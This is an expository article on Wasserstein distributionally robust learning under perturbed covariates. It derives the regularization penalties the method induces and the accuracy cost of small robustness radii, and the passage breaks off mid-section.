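# The accuracy cost of Wasserstein distributionally robust learning under perturbed covariates

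## The robust objective and the two kinds of error it weighs

Wasserstein distributionally robust learning fits predictive models for use on data that may differ from the training data. It minimizes the average loss under the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data, whereas an ordinary fit minimizes the average loss on the training data itself. The method belongs to distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which researchers commonly trace to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024). If the data do not change, a robust model usually predicts somewhat worse than an ordinary one, so anyone choosing the method has to weigh that loss of accuracy against the protection.

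### Learning from a single distribution

In supervised learning, a computer uses examples with known outcomes to fit a rule for predicting outcomes. Each example pairs a vector x of input variables, called covariates, with an outcome y, called the response or label. A hospital might predict a patient's length of stay from age, blood pressure and laboratory values. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, follow the usual convention of calling the problem regression if the response is continuous and classification if it is discrete.

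A loss function ℓ scores each prediction error. Least-squares regression uses the squared loss (y − θᵀx)², where θ is the coefficient vector of a linear model. The natural choice for classification is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It is discontinuous and hard to minimize, so in practice training uses an easier surrogate loss, such as the hinge loss or the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)) for labels +1 and −1.

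The aim is a low expected loss under the distribution P that generates the data. Nobody knows P, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) puts the n training examples in its place:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

*Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) lists two weaknesses of this approach: the fit can be unstable when the sample size n is small, and it may generalize poorly when later data come from a different distribution.

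A made-up example illustrates the second weakness. The response is the temperature of a room, and two thermometers in the room both measure it exactly in the training data. The models 10x₁ − 9x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ then both predict perfectly and have the same training loss. If the second thermometer later reads half a degree too high, the first model's prediction falls by 4.5 degrees, while the second model's rises by a quarter of a degree.

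### The Wasserstein distance

To say that one distribution is near another, one needs a distance between distributions. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, picture each distribution as a pile of dirt and the distance as the least cost of turning one pile into the other. Formally, for an order p between 1 and infinity,

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

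Here π ranges over transport plans, which specify how much mass goes from each point z to each point z′. The function d is the transport cost of moving a data point from one value to another. A higher order p gives long moves more weight. At p = ∞, the distance is the length of the longest move in the best plan.

As an example, consider a distribution with a quarter of its mass at each of the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Chen and Paschalidis note that for equally weighted points on a line, the optimal transport plan matches them in sorted order, which makes the Wasserstein distance easy to compute.

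| Change to the points 0, 1, 2, 3 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every point moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the last point moves, from 3 to 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the second row the average move is 4/4 = 1, the root mean square move is √(16/4) = 2, and the longest is 4.

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P is the set of all distributions Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε. When ε = 1, the ball contains the uniform shift for every order p, but it contains the single long move only for p = 1. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann show that the distance between any two distributions never falls as p rises, so at a given radius a higher order means a smaller ball and a weaker adversary.

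Such balls also contain distributions that put mass where the sample has none. Chen and Paschalidis give this as one reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of discrepancy. The distributions in a Kullback-Leibler ball around a sample only reweight the sample's points, so none of them can include the faulty thermometer reading.

### The objective

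Wasserstein DRO chooses the model that solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum game. The modeller picks θ, and a fictitious adversary then picks the distribution in the ball that maximizes the expected loss. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, note that this adversary is strong because it has full knowledge of both the model and the data distribution when it chooses. At radius zero the ball contains only P, so the robust objective is the ordinary one. For many losses, the inner maximum equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the coefficients.

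In practice, the ball is centred on the training sample. Mehrabi and colleagues centre it on the true distribution instead, which amounts to assuming unlimited data. This lets them isolate the part of the accuracy loss that no amount of data would remove.

### Moving the covariates and fixing the labels

The transport cost determines what the adversary can change. Most of the work on the accuracy cost uses

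$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}.$$

Moving any mass from one label to another then has infinite cost, which puts the resulting distribution outside every ball of finite radius, so the adversary can move only the covariates. Mehrabi and colleagues adopt this cost for simplicity and say that their results extend to distances that also let the response move. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) replaces the infinite cost with a finite cost κ, which suits data with labelling errors because the adversary can use part of its budget to flip labels.

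An adversary that moves only the covariates can still change the relation between covariates and labels. Each moved point keeps its old label, so the same x may now go with a different y. Under covariate shift, by contrast, the distribution of inputs changes but the label depends on the inputs as before. The covariate-only adversary is closer to measurement error or deliberate tampering, and it can do damage that covariate shift alone would not.

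The norm ‖x − x′‖ determines how far several covariates can move together in a perturbation of a given size. With the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change in any one covariate), a perturbation of size 1 can move every covariate by 1 at once. With the Euclidean norm, the squared changes must sum to 1. For a linear model, the largest change in the prediction per unit of perturbation is the dual norm of its coefficients, ‖θ‖∗. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the sum of absolute coefficients, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. The thermometer model 10x₁ − 9x₂ therefore has a dual norm of 19 when perturbations are measured in the ℓ∞ norm and about 13.5 when they are measured in the Euclidean norm. For the averaging model, the figures are 1 and about 0.7.

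The norm combines changes in different variables, so their units matter. Without rescaling, a one-year change in age would count the same as a one-degree change in temperature. Chen and Paschalidis start from standardized covariates. They suggest the ℓ∞ norm when the modeller expects few variables to matter and the Euclidean norm when nearly all of them do, though their version also allows the response to move. A modeller can also hold some covariates fixed, which changes how much accuracy the robust model loses.

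### An average budget or a budget for each point

At p = ∞ no point may move further than ε, and every point may move that far. The worst expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

which is the objective of adversarial training, the practice of fitting a model to the most damaging small perturbation of each example. For finite p the limit applies to an average. The adversary may leave some points alone and push others well beyond ε, provided that the mean p-th power of the moves stays within ε^p.

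For linear regression with squared loss and p ≥ 2, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) prove in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* that the worst case exactly equals that of an adversary who gives each training point its own budget tᵢ, subject to the average limit, and increases that point's absolute error by tᵢ‖θ‖∗.

Suppose two points have errors of 1 and 7, and the radius and dual norm are both 1. The mean squared error without perturbation is 25. With p = ∞, the errors grow to 2 and 8, and the mean squared error rises to 34. With p = 2, the adversary maximizes the mean squared error by moving the first point 0.2 and the second 1.4, which gives errors of 1.2 and 8.4 and a mean squared error of 36. Under squared loss, an average budget therefore goes mostly to the points that the model already predicts badly.

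Under the 0-1 loss, the adversary uses the same budget on the points that need the least movement to cross the decision boundary. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes this calculation as a fractional knapsack problem and credits it to Ho-Nguyen and Wright. The adversary moves the closest points first, then uses what is left of the budget to move part of the next point's mass. Suppose four correctly classified points lie at distances 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 from the boundary, and the radius is again 1. With p = ∞, the adversary can reach the first two (a point on the boundary counts as an error), so the error rate is 50%. With p = 2, the squared distances moved can add up to at most 4. The first two points use 1.25 of that, and the remaining 2.75 is enough to move about 69% of the third point's mass, so the error rate is about 67%.

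Orders p below 2 do not work with squared loss, because the adversary can make the expected loss arbitrarily large. Moving a small fraction m of the mass a distance D uses mD^p of the budget ε^p and adds roughly mD² to the expected loss. If m shrinks as D grows so that mD^p stays equal to ε^p, the added loss is about ε^p D^(2−p), which grows without limit when p is below 2. Stefansson and colleagues exclude those orders for this reason, and Mehrabi and colleagues work with p = 2.

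### Standard risk and worst-case risk

A model's standard risk R(θ) is its expected loss on new data from the undisturbed distribution. Its worst-case risk R_ε(θ) is its largest expected loss over all distributions in the ball. The worst-case risk is always at least as large as the standard risk because the ball contains the undisturbed distribution.

The accuracy cost compares two models on undisturbed data. It is the standard risk of the robust model minus the lowest standard risk that any model in the class attains:

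$$\text{accuracy cost}=R(\theta_\varepsilon)-\min_\theta R(\theta),\qquad \theta_\varepsilon\ \text{minimizes}\ R_\varepsilon.$$

The accuracy cost is the difference in standard risk between the model the robust objective selects and the model with the lowest standard risk. Suppose model A has a standard risk of 1.0 and a worst-case risk of 3.0, while model B has 1.2 and 2.0. If these are the only candidates, the robust objective selects B, which lowers the worst-case risk by 1.0 at an accuracy cost of 0.2. The gap of 0.8 between B's two risks is a different quantity, and it would exist even if B had the lowest standard risk. Because A has the lower standard risk and B has the lower worst-case risk, both lie on the Pareto curve, the set of risk pairs where lowering either risk means raising the other.

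A distribution on which every model does badly raises the worst-case risk, even though no choice of model could have helped. Regret corrects for this by taking a model's risk on a distribution and subtracting the lowest risk that any model in the class attains there.

The remaining quantity is sensitivity, the rate at which a model's worst-case risk rises as the radius grows from zero. Drawing on earlier work, Mehrabi and colleagues state that for sufficiently smooth losses

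$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=R(\theta)+\varepsilon\,V(\theta)+O(\varepsilon^2),\qquad V(\theta)=\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q},\quad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

with the gradient taken here in the covariates alone because the labels cannot move. V(θ) is the sensitivity. It measures how steeply the loss changes, on average, as the covariates move. The formula needs a gradient, and the 0-1 loss is flat everywhere except at its jump, so classification error requires a separate calculation.

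### Two meanings of stability

When people call a robust model stable, they mean either that it has low sensitivity or that the fitted model changes little from one training sample to the next. Sensitivity describes how a single model responds to a shift in the data, whatever procedure produced it, while variability between samples is a property of the fitting procedure.

Either can occur without the other. With unlimited data from one distribution, a procedure with a unique answer returns the same coefficients every time, but those coefficients may be large and the predictions very sensitive to moved covariates. Conversely, a rule that always predicts the average of three training responses ignores the covariates, so its sensitivity to them is zero, but its prediction would change noticeably with three new training examples.

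Sampling error and distribution shift are easily confused because the same objective protects against both. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues introduces the Wasserstein ball as protection against sampling error, with the radius ε as the largest estimation error worth guarding against. Sampling error leads to the optimizer's curse. Even when the sample represents P without bias, the minimized training loss is on average at or below the lowest risk attainable under P, because the model is fitted to accidents of the sample. The fitted model's true risk is at or above that lowest risk. Chen and Paschalidis also consider contaminated test data, where the distribution itself has changed. A reported gain in "stability" can therefore mean less overfitting on unchanged data or better performance on changed data, and only the second helps show whether protection against a shift was worth the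 loss in accuracy.

These definitions leave three questions. How much accuracy is lost for a given radius, norm and data distribution? When is that loss worth accepting? The evidence that Mehrabi and colleagues cite on adversarial training is mixed. It worsened performance on undisturbed inputs in some studies and improved it in another with very few training data. Improvement is possible because, with a finite sample, the comparison is with ERM, whose standard risk is usually above the minimum. Do regression and classification differ? In their population analysis, linear regression shows a trade-off between the two risks, but for two spherical Gaussian classes and Euclidean perturbations, a single linear classifier minimizes both.

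## How the worst case becomes a penalty on the model

The ball around the data contains infinitely many distributions, so checking each one to find the worst is impossible. For linear models, however, the worst-case risk often has a closed form that combines the ordinary loss with ε‖θ‖∗, the radius times the dual norm of the coefficients. This term penalizes large coefficients and pulls them away from the values that minimize standard risk, which causes the accuracy cost.

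Statisticians had long penalized coefficients to curb overfitting. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) credits El Ghaoui and Lebret with what seems to be the first link between such penalties and robustness. They showed that least squares under the worst data perturbation of a given overall size amounts to ridge regression (Tikhonov regularization), which penalizes the sum of squared coefficients. Xu and colleagues later let each covariate vary within its own limit and obtained the Lasso, which penalizes the sum of absolute coefficients. Wasserstein DRO yields methods closely related to both ridge regression and the Lasso.

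### From a budget to a price

The mean p-th power of the distances the adversary moves points can be at most ε^p. Duality replaces this limit with a penalty of λ ≥ 0 per unit of that mean.

Take any distribution Q in the ball and a transport plan π that reaches it within the budget. Adding and subtracting the cost of the moves gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(\theta;x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^p\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|x'-x\|^p .$$

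The last term is at most λε^p because the plan respects the budget. The first term is an average of net gains, loss minus cost, and it can only rise if every point goes wherever its own net gain is largest. The sum of these two upper limits is therefore at least as large as the expected loss under any Q in the ball, whatever the price. Strong duality is the further fact that at the best price the bound is exact:

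$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{x'}\big[\ell(\theta;x',y_i)-\lambda\|x'-x_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

(The supremum, "sup", is the maximum, or the value approached where no maximum exists.) The search over distributions has become a search over one number, λ, with a separate small problem at each data point. The points no longer share a budget. Instead, each move carries a penalty set by λ and is worthwhile only if it raises the loss by at least that much. Kuhn and colleagues identify λ as the Lagrange multiplier of the Wasserstein constraint, so it also measures how fast the worst-case risk rises as the budget ε^p grows. For this result with finite p, Stefansson and colleagues need only that the loss is measurable and that its average over the training data is above minus infinity.

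### Squared loss at p = 2

By the definition of the dual norm, a move of length t can raise the absolute error at a point by up to t‖θ‖∗. Let rᵢ = yᵢ − θᵀxᵢ be the residual. The problem at point i then involves a single number:

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\ \big(|r_i|+t\|\theta\|_*\big)^2-\lambda t^2 .$$

If λ is below ‖θ‖∗², the gain outgrows the cost and the supremum is infinite. If λ is above ‖θ‖∗², setting the derivative to zero gives

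$$t_i=\frac{|r_i|\,\|\theta\|_*}{\lambda-\|\theta\|_*^2},\qquad\text{with net value}\qquad \frac{\lambda\,r_i^2}{\lambda-\|\theta\|_*^2}.$$

Each point moves in proportion to its residual. Write M for the mean squared error. It remains to minimize λε² + λM/(λ − ‖θ‖∗²) over λ. The minimum lies at λ = ‖θ‖∗² + ‖θ‖∗√M/ε, and substituting this value gives

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=\big(\sqrt{M}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2 .$$

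In the earlier two-point example, M = 25 and the radius and dual norm are both 1. The optimal Lagrange multiplier is then 6, and the formula gives (5 + 1)² = 36, as before.

Minimizing (√M + ε‖θ‖∗)² is the same as minimizing √M + ε‖θ‖∗. If the perturbation norm is ℓ∞, the dual norm is the sum of absolute coefficients and the problem is the square-root Lasso, a variant of the Lasso that adds its penalty to the root mean squared error instead of the mean squared error. Stefansson and colleagues attribute this equivalence to Blanchet, Kang and Murthy. The derivation also works with the true distribution at the centre of the ball, in which case M is the standard risk R(θ). The robust model then minimizes √R(θ) + ε‖θ‖∗, so only the second term can move the solution away from the minimizer of R(θ).

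### Other orders, and adversarial training at the far end

Stefansson and colleagues call their result on per-point budgets, which covers every p from 2 to infinity, the robust quadratic form:

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=\max_{t_i\ge0,\ \frac1n\sum t_i^p\le\varepsilon^p}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\theta\|_*\big)^2 .$$

The proof substitutes νᵢ = tᵢ^p. The budget constraint is then linear in ν, and the objective contains only the powers ν^(1/p) and ν^(2/p), which are concave when p is at least 2. Because the problem maximizes a concave function under one linear constraint, it has the same optimal value as its dual, which is the formula with the multiplier λ.

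When p < 2, no dual multiplier is large enough to keep the adversary's objective finite, which is the dual counterpart of the infinite worst case described earlier. The exception is θ = 0, because that model ignores the covariates and perturbing them doesn't change its loss. Squared loss with p = 1 therefore always produces the zero model.

Expanding the square shows what the order changes. At p = ∞ each tᵢ equals ε. With A for the mean absolute error, the two ends are

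$$p=2:\quad M+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\sqrt{M}+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2,$$
$$p=\infty:\quad M+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\,A+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2 .$$

The second line is the objective of adversarial training for linear regression. It differs from the square-root Lasso objective only in the middle term, which has the mean absolute error instead of the root mean squared error. In the two-point example, A is 4 and √M is 5, which is why the earlier totals were 34 at p = ∞ and 36 at p = 2. For p between 2 and ∞, the worst-case risk lies between these totals; at p = 3 it is about 35.0.

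The order therefore matters more when the residuals are more unequal. For normally distributed errors, A is about 80% of √M, so the two middle terms differ by a fifth. A few very large residuals would widen the gap.

### Hinge and logistic loss at p = 1

In binary classification the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) depend on the data through the margin m = yθᵀx, which is positive when the classifier is right. As the margin falls, both losses rise at a rate of at most 1. They never outgrow the distance moved, so even the strong adversary at p = 1 produces a finite worst case. Let h stand for either loss. At a point with margin mᵢ the adversary solves

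$$\sup_{t\ge0}\ h\big(m_i-t\|\theta\|_*\big)-\lambda t .$$

If λ is at least ‖θ‖∗, moving never pays, because each unit of distance costs λ and adds at most ‖θ‖∗ to the loss. The best move is then t = 0 and the value is the ordinary loss h(mᵢ). If λ is below ‖θ‖∗, the supremum is infinite, because far enough out the loss rises at a rate arbitrarily close to ‖θ‖∗. The lowest usable price is thus λ = ‖θ‖∗, and

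$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(m_i)+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_* .$$

*Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) proves this for both losses with the labels fixed. The logistic loss gives penalized logistic regression, and the hinge loss gives a support vector machine with a norm penalty. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain the classical penalized models by letting the cost of moving a label tend to infinity. The transport cost on the covariates then determines which norm appears in the penalty, and the radius determines the penalty's weight.

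Few real shifts resemble the distributions behind this formula, which move a small fraction of the mass a long way. Suppose a single point has margin 2, with a dual norm of 1 and a radius of 0.5. Moving the whole point by 0.5 lowers its margin to 1.5 and leaves the hinge loss at zero. Moving 10% of its mass by 5 gives that part a loss of 4, for an expected loss of 0.4. Moving 1% by 50 gives an expected loss of 0.49. The expected loss approaches the full penalty of 0.5 as the fraction moved shrinks and the distance grows, but no distribution in the ball attains it.

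At p = ∞ both losses take a different form:

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h\big(m_i-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big).$$

Here the penalty is inside the loss. At a radius of 0.5, the point with margin 2 adds nothing to the hinge loss, while points near or beyond the boundary incur the full penalty. For orders between 1 and ∞, the p = 1 formula is still an upper bound, because a ball of higher order is smaller. For the squared hinge loss at p = 2, Chu and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is exactly (√(mean loss) + ε‖θ‖∗)², the same form as in regression.

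### When the p = 1 formula is exact

Chu and colleagues show that the worst-case risk equals the training loss plus εL if two conditions hold. The first is that, starting from any training point, the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. The second is that, for each training point, there are points at least ε away where the average rise in loss per unit of distance is as close to L as desired. For the hinge and logistic losses, L is ‖θ‖∗, and the second condition holds at every radius ε because the loss is steepest far out on the wrong side of the boundary.

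This assumes that the covariates can move that far. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the penalty formula is exact for all convex losses at p = 1 if the data can take any value. In their example with a limit, there is one data point at 0, the loss is max(0, x − 1), and x cannot exceed 2. The formula gives a worst-case risk of ε, but for radii below 2 the true value is ε/2. Many covariates have such limits, including percentages, pixel intensities and most laboratory values. For these, the penalty overstates the worst-case risk, and the fitted model is more conservative than the stated radius requires.

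A loss that levels off causes a similar failure. Chu and colleagues consider a loss that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as θᵀx goes from −1 to 1 and is flat on either side. With a single data point at x = 0, the loss starts at ½, and the worst case rises by ½‖θ‖∗ per unit of radius until it reaches its maximum of 1 at ε = 1/‖θ‖∗. For a point that starts at θᵀx = −3, the rate is only ¼‖θ‖∗ because the point has to cross part of the flat region before its loss starts to rise, so no single penalty fits both points. The 0-1 loss also levels off, and its jump makes the problem worse, so the increase in classification error needs separate treatment.

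Regression losses with linear tails, such as the Huber loss, also gain the penalty ε‖θ‖∗ at p = 1. Such an added norm penalty is rare at higher orders, but Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, find one for models of a chosen quantile α of the response. The loss is α per unit when the prediction is too low and 1 − α per unit when it is too high. Their adversary may also move the response, so the penalty is c·ε times the dual norm of the coefficients with an extra entry of −1 for the response, where c depends on the order. For the 90% quantile, c is 0.9 at p = 1, 0.3 at p = 2 and 0.18 at p = ∞. For the median, it is 0.5 at every order.

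The result holds only after the intercept is optimized. For p > 1, the robust model has the same slopes as the penalized one, but its intercept shifts as the radius grows, upwards for quantiles above the median. Zhang and colleagues also prove that for p > 1 this is the only convex loss, up to shifting and rescaling, that yields an added penalty in this way.

### Smooth losses and the gradient

Most other models, including neural networks, have no such formula, but we can approximate the worst-case loss when the radius ε is small. A differentiable loss is almost linear near x, so moving x a distance t(x) in the worst direction increases the loss by about t(x)‖∇ₓℓ‖∗. The adversary maximizes the average increase subject to E[t(x)^p] ≤ ε^p. By Hölder's inequality with 1/p + 1/q = 1, this average is at most εV(θ), the sensitivity term in the earlier expansion R(θ) + εV(θ).

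The adversary reaches the cap by making t(x) proportional to ‖∇ₓℓ‖∗^(q−1), which uses more of the budget where the loss is steeper. The penalty is therefore the power mean, with exponent q, of the size of the loss gradient with respect to the inputs. Stefansson and colleagues credit Gao, Chen and Kleywegt with the general correspondence between Wasserstein DRO and gradient penalties.

If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the linear approximation is off by at most Lt²/2 at a point that moves a distance t. When p is at least 2, the average of t² is at most ε², so the total error is at most Lε²/2.

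For squared loss, the expansion agrees with the exact formulas to first order in ε. The gradient has dual norm 2|r|‖θ‖∗, so V(θ) is 2‖θ‖∗√M at p = 2 and 2‖θ‖∗A at p = ∞. Multiplied by ε, these are the middle terms of the exact formulas, and the expansion omits only ε²‖θ‖∗².

For the logistic loss, the gradient's dual norm is ‖θ‖∗ times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. A point with margin 3 has a wrong-label probability of about 5%, so at p = ∞ and a small radius it adds roughly 0.05ε‖θ‖∗ to the worst-case loss. The p = 1 formula adds the full ε‖θ‖∗, about twenty times as much. The expansion fails at p = 1 because the adversary makes long moves even when the radius is tiny, and the slope at the data no longer describes how much those moves raise the loss. The same radius can therefore give very different amounts of regularization at different orders p.

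### What each norm does to the coefficients

The two thermometers from the first section show how the perturbation norm affects the choice of model. Any weights that sum to 1 fit the training data perfectly, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty. If perturbations are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the penalty is |θ₁| + |θ₂|. This rules out 10x₁ − 9x₂, but the average and either thermometer alone all have a penalty of 1. Averaging gives no protection because the adversary can push both readings by ε in the same direction. Under the Euclidean norm, a push on one reading leaves less for the other, so the average is preferred, with a penalty of about 0.71 compared with 1 for a single thermometer.

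In larger models, too, the penalty depends on the norm used to measure changes in the covariates. The ℓ∞ norm leads to a Lasso-type penalty, which sets some coefficients exactly to zero and tends to keep only one of several near-duplicate covariates. The Euclidean norm leads to a penalty that shrinks the coefficients together and spreads weight over covariates that carry the same information.

In the Euclidean case at p = 2, every robust solution is also a ridge regression solution, as long as the coefficients and the training error are both nonzero. Setting the derivative of √M + ε‖θ‖₂ to zero gives the same equation as minimizing M + ρ‖θ‖₂² with ρ = ε√M/‖θ‖₂. The ridge weight ρ therefore depends on the solution, and it is larger when the fit is poor and when the coefficients are small.

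Chu and colleagues obtain an exact ridge penalty at p = 1 with the transport cost ‖z′ − z‖₂‖z′ + z‖₂, where z contains the covariates and the response. Moving a point to its mirror image −z has zero transport cost, however far away that is. This is hard to defend as an account of how data might go wrong, and the norm penalties have a more natural interpretation.

Ordinary ridge regression never sets every coefficient to zero, but the robust model does so once the radius is large enough. Stefansson and colleagues prove that θ = 0 is optimal exactly when

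$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{n^{1/p}\,\|y\|_q},$$

where X is the matrix of training covariates and the norm in the numerator is the perturbation norm. For p = 2, standardized covariates and a centred response, this threshold has a simple meaning. Under the ℓ∞ norm it is the largest absolute correlation between any covariate and the response. Under the Euclidean norm it is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations. With ten covariates that each have a correlation of 0.2 with the response, the model vanishes at a radius of 0.2 in the first case and about 0.63 in the second. A radius of 0.3 would thus wipe out one model and leave the other with nonzero coefficients.

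### Why the units matter

Changing a covariate's units changes the penalty but not the least-squares predictions. If an analyst records height in centimetres instead of metres, the least-squares coefficient shrinks by a factor of 100, which leaves every prediction the same. But a coefficient of 2 per metre adds 2ε to an ℓ∞-based penalty, while the equivalent 0.02 per centimetre adds 0.02ε. The penalty shrinks because the same radius now allows the adversary a smaller error. A radius of 0.1 allows an error of ten centimetres when height is in metres and one millimetre when it is in centimetres.

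Standardizing the covariates removes the effect of arbitrary units but assumes that an error of one standard deviation is equally plausible in every covariate. That assumption may be wrong. In hospital records, age varies widely between patients but is usually close to exact, while a noisy laboratory test may vary little between patients and have errors that are large relative to that variation.

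A modeller who knows more about how the covariates may shift can build that knowledge into the transport cost. Chu and colleagues allow perturbations of the form Bᵀu, with transport cost ‖u‖, and show that for squared loss at p = 2 the penalty becomes ε‖Bθ‖∗. If B is diagonal with entries sⱼ, one unit of transport cost moves covariate j by sⱼ, and the penalty weights each coefficient by how far its covariate can plausibly drift. If sⱼ is zero, covariate j stays fixed and its coefficient is not penalized.

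B can also link covariates. If the two thermometers can only drift by the same amount, B is the single row (1, 1) and the penalty is ε|θ₁ + θ₂|. This equals ε for both the average and 10x₁ − 9x₂, because a shared drift of one degree moves each prediction by one degree. The large opposing coefficients do no harm against this adversary, so the penalty does not discourage them.

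## What a small radius costs and what it buys

For smooth losses and small radii, the penalties in the previous section all reduce to the standard risk plus the radius times the sensitivity. From this we can work out how fast the accuracy cost grows as the radius increases from zero, and how much protection the radius provides. Bartl and co-authors proved the first step of the derivation below, and the rest is elementary algebra added here, not a published theorem.

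### The derivation

Write f for the standard risk and g for the sensitivity. Assume that f has a unique minimizer θ₀ and that g is smooth near it. Assume also that the Hessian H of f (its matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite at θ₀, so that standard risk rises in every direction away from θ₀. For a small change d in the coefficients,

$$f(\theta_0+d)\approx f(\theta_0)+\tfrac12 d^\top H d,\qquad g(\theta_0+d)\approx g(\theta_0)+\nabla g^\top d .$$

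Standard risk has no linear term because its slope is zero at its own minimum. Sensitivity usually does have a slope there. Minimizing f + εg over d gives d = −εH⁻¹∇g. With k = ∇gᵀH⁻¹∇g, the leading-order changes from θ₀ to the robust model are:

| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Coefficients | −εH⁻¹∇g |
| Sensitivity | −εk |
| Standard risk | +ε²k/2 |
| Worst-case risk at radius ε | −ε²k/2 |

The last row adds the rise in standard risk, ε²k/2, to the change in the penalty, ε × (−εk).

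The worst-case gain is of order ε², the same order as the remainder omitted from f + εg. The result still holds because the two models are only about ε apart. If the remainder varies smoothly with the model, it differs between them by order ε³. For squared loss at p = 2, the remainder is ε²‖θ‖∗², which satisfies this condition. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) derives the second-order term for more general problems, but its conditions exclude distributions with point masses, and therefore any training sample, and require a concavity condition that squared loss does not meet.

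Suppose y = x + r, where x and r are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is squared error, p = 2 and the radius is 0.1. Then θ₀ = 1, H = 2, ∇g = 2 and k = 2. The approximation predicts a coefficient of 0.9 and a standard risk of 1.01, up from 1. The exact formula from the previous section gives 0.8995 and 1.0101. The worst-case risk falls by 0.011, from 1.21 to 1.199, compared with a predicted fall of 0.01.

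Training with a small radius reduces accuracy only slightly, but it also gives little protection against an adversary with that radius. The adversary adds 0.21 to the ordinary model's risk, and robust training removes about a twentieth of that increase. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) state more generally, in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, that re-optimizing the model yields no first-order gain in the worst-case value over keeping a minimizer of the ordinary objective.

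How the accuracy cost scales with the adversary's budget depends on the budget's units. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, often square the transport cost and state the budget in squared units, so the same accuracy cost is proportional to the budget rather than to its square.

### How the coefficients move

Bartl and colleagues prove that the optimizer's rate of change at radius zero is −H⁻¹∇g for orders p strictly between 1 and infinity, under smoothness and growth conditions on the loss. For squared loss at p = 2 with fixed responses, they obtain

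$$\theta_\varepsilon\approx\theta_0-\varepsilon\sqrt{R(\theta_0)}\;D^{-1}h,\qquad D=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

Here h is θ₀/‖θ₀‖₂ for Euclidean perturbations and the vector of signs of θ₀ for ℓ∞ perturbations. In a simulation with 2,000 observations and ten independent covariates, this formula closely matched the exact change in the square-root Lasso coefficients.

They call the effect shrinkage, but an individual coefficient can grow because of the factor D⁻¹. For example, suppose two covariates have unit variance and correlation 0.8, their coefficients are 2 and 0.5, and the residual variance is 1. At a Euclidean radius of 0.05, the formula changes the coefficients to about 1.89 and 0.57. Because the covariates are correlated, the increase in the second coefficient partly offsets the decrease in the first, so the norm of the coefficients falls with little loss of fit.

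The same formula gives k = 2R(θ₀)hᵀD⁻¹h. With the correlation still at 0.8 and Euclidean perturbations, k is about 1.1 if the two coefficients are equal and 10 if they are equal and opposite. With opposite coefficients, the predictions depend on the difference between two similar covariates, which varies little. Shrinking the coefficients by a given amount therefore changes the predictions little, so the robust model shrinks them a lot. Both the loss of accuracy and the worst-case gain are nine times as large as with equal coefficients.

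### Training for part of the budget

A modeller does not have to train at the radius that the adversary can actually use. Let ε be the adversary's true budget and tε the training radius. The coefficients then move by −tεH⁻¹∇g and the sensitivity falls by tεk. This gives

$$\text{accuracy cost}=\frac{t^2\varepsilon^2k}{2},\qquad \text{worst-case gain}=\varepsilon^2k\Big(t-\frac{t^2}{2}\Big).$$

In units of ε²k/2, the two amounts are:

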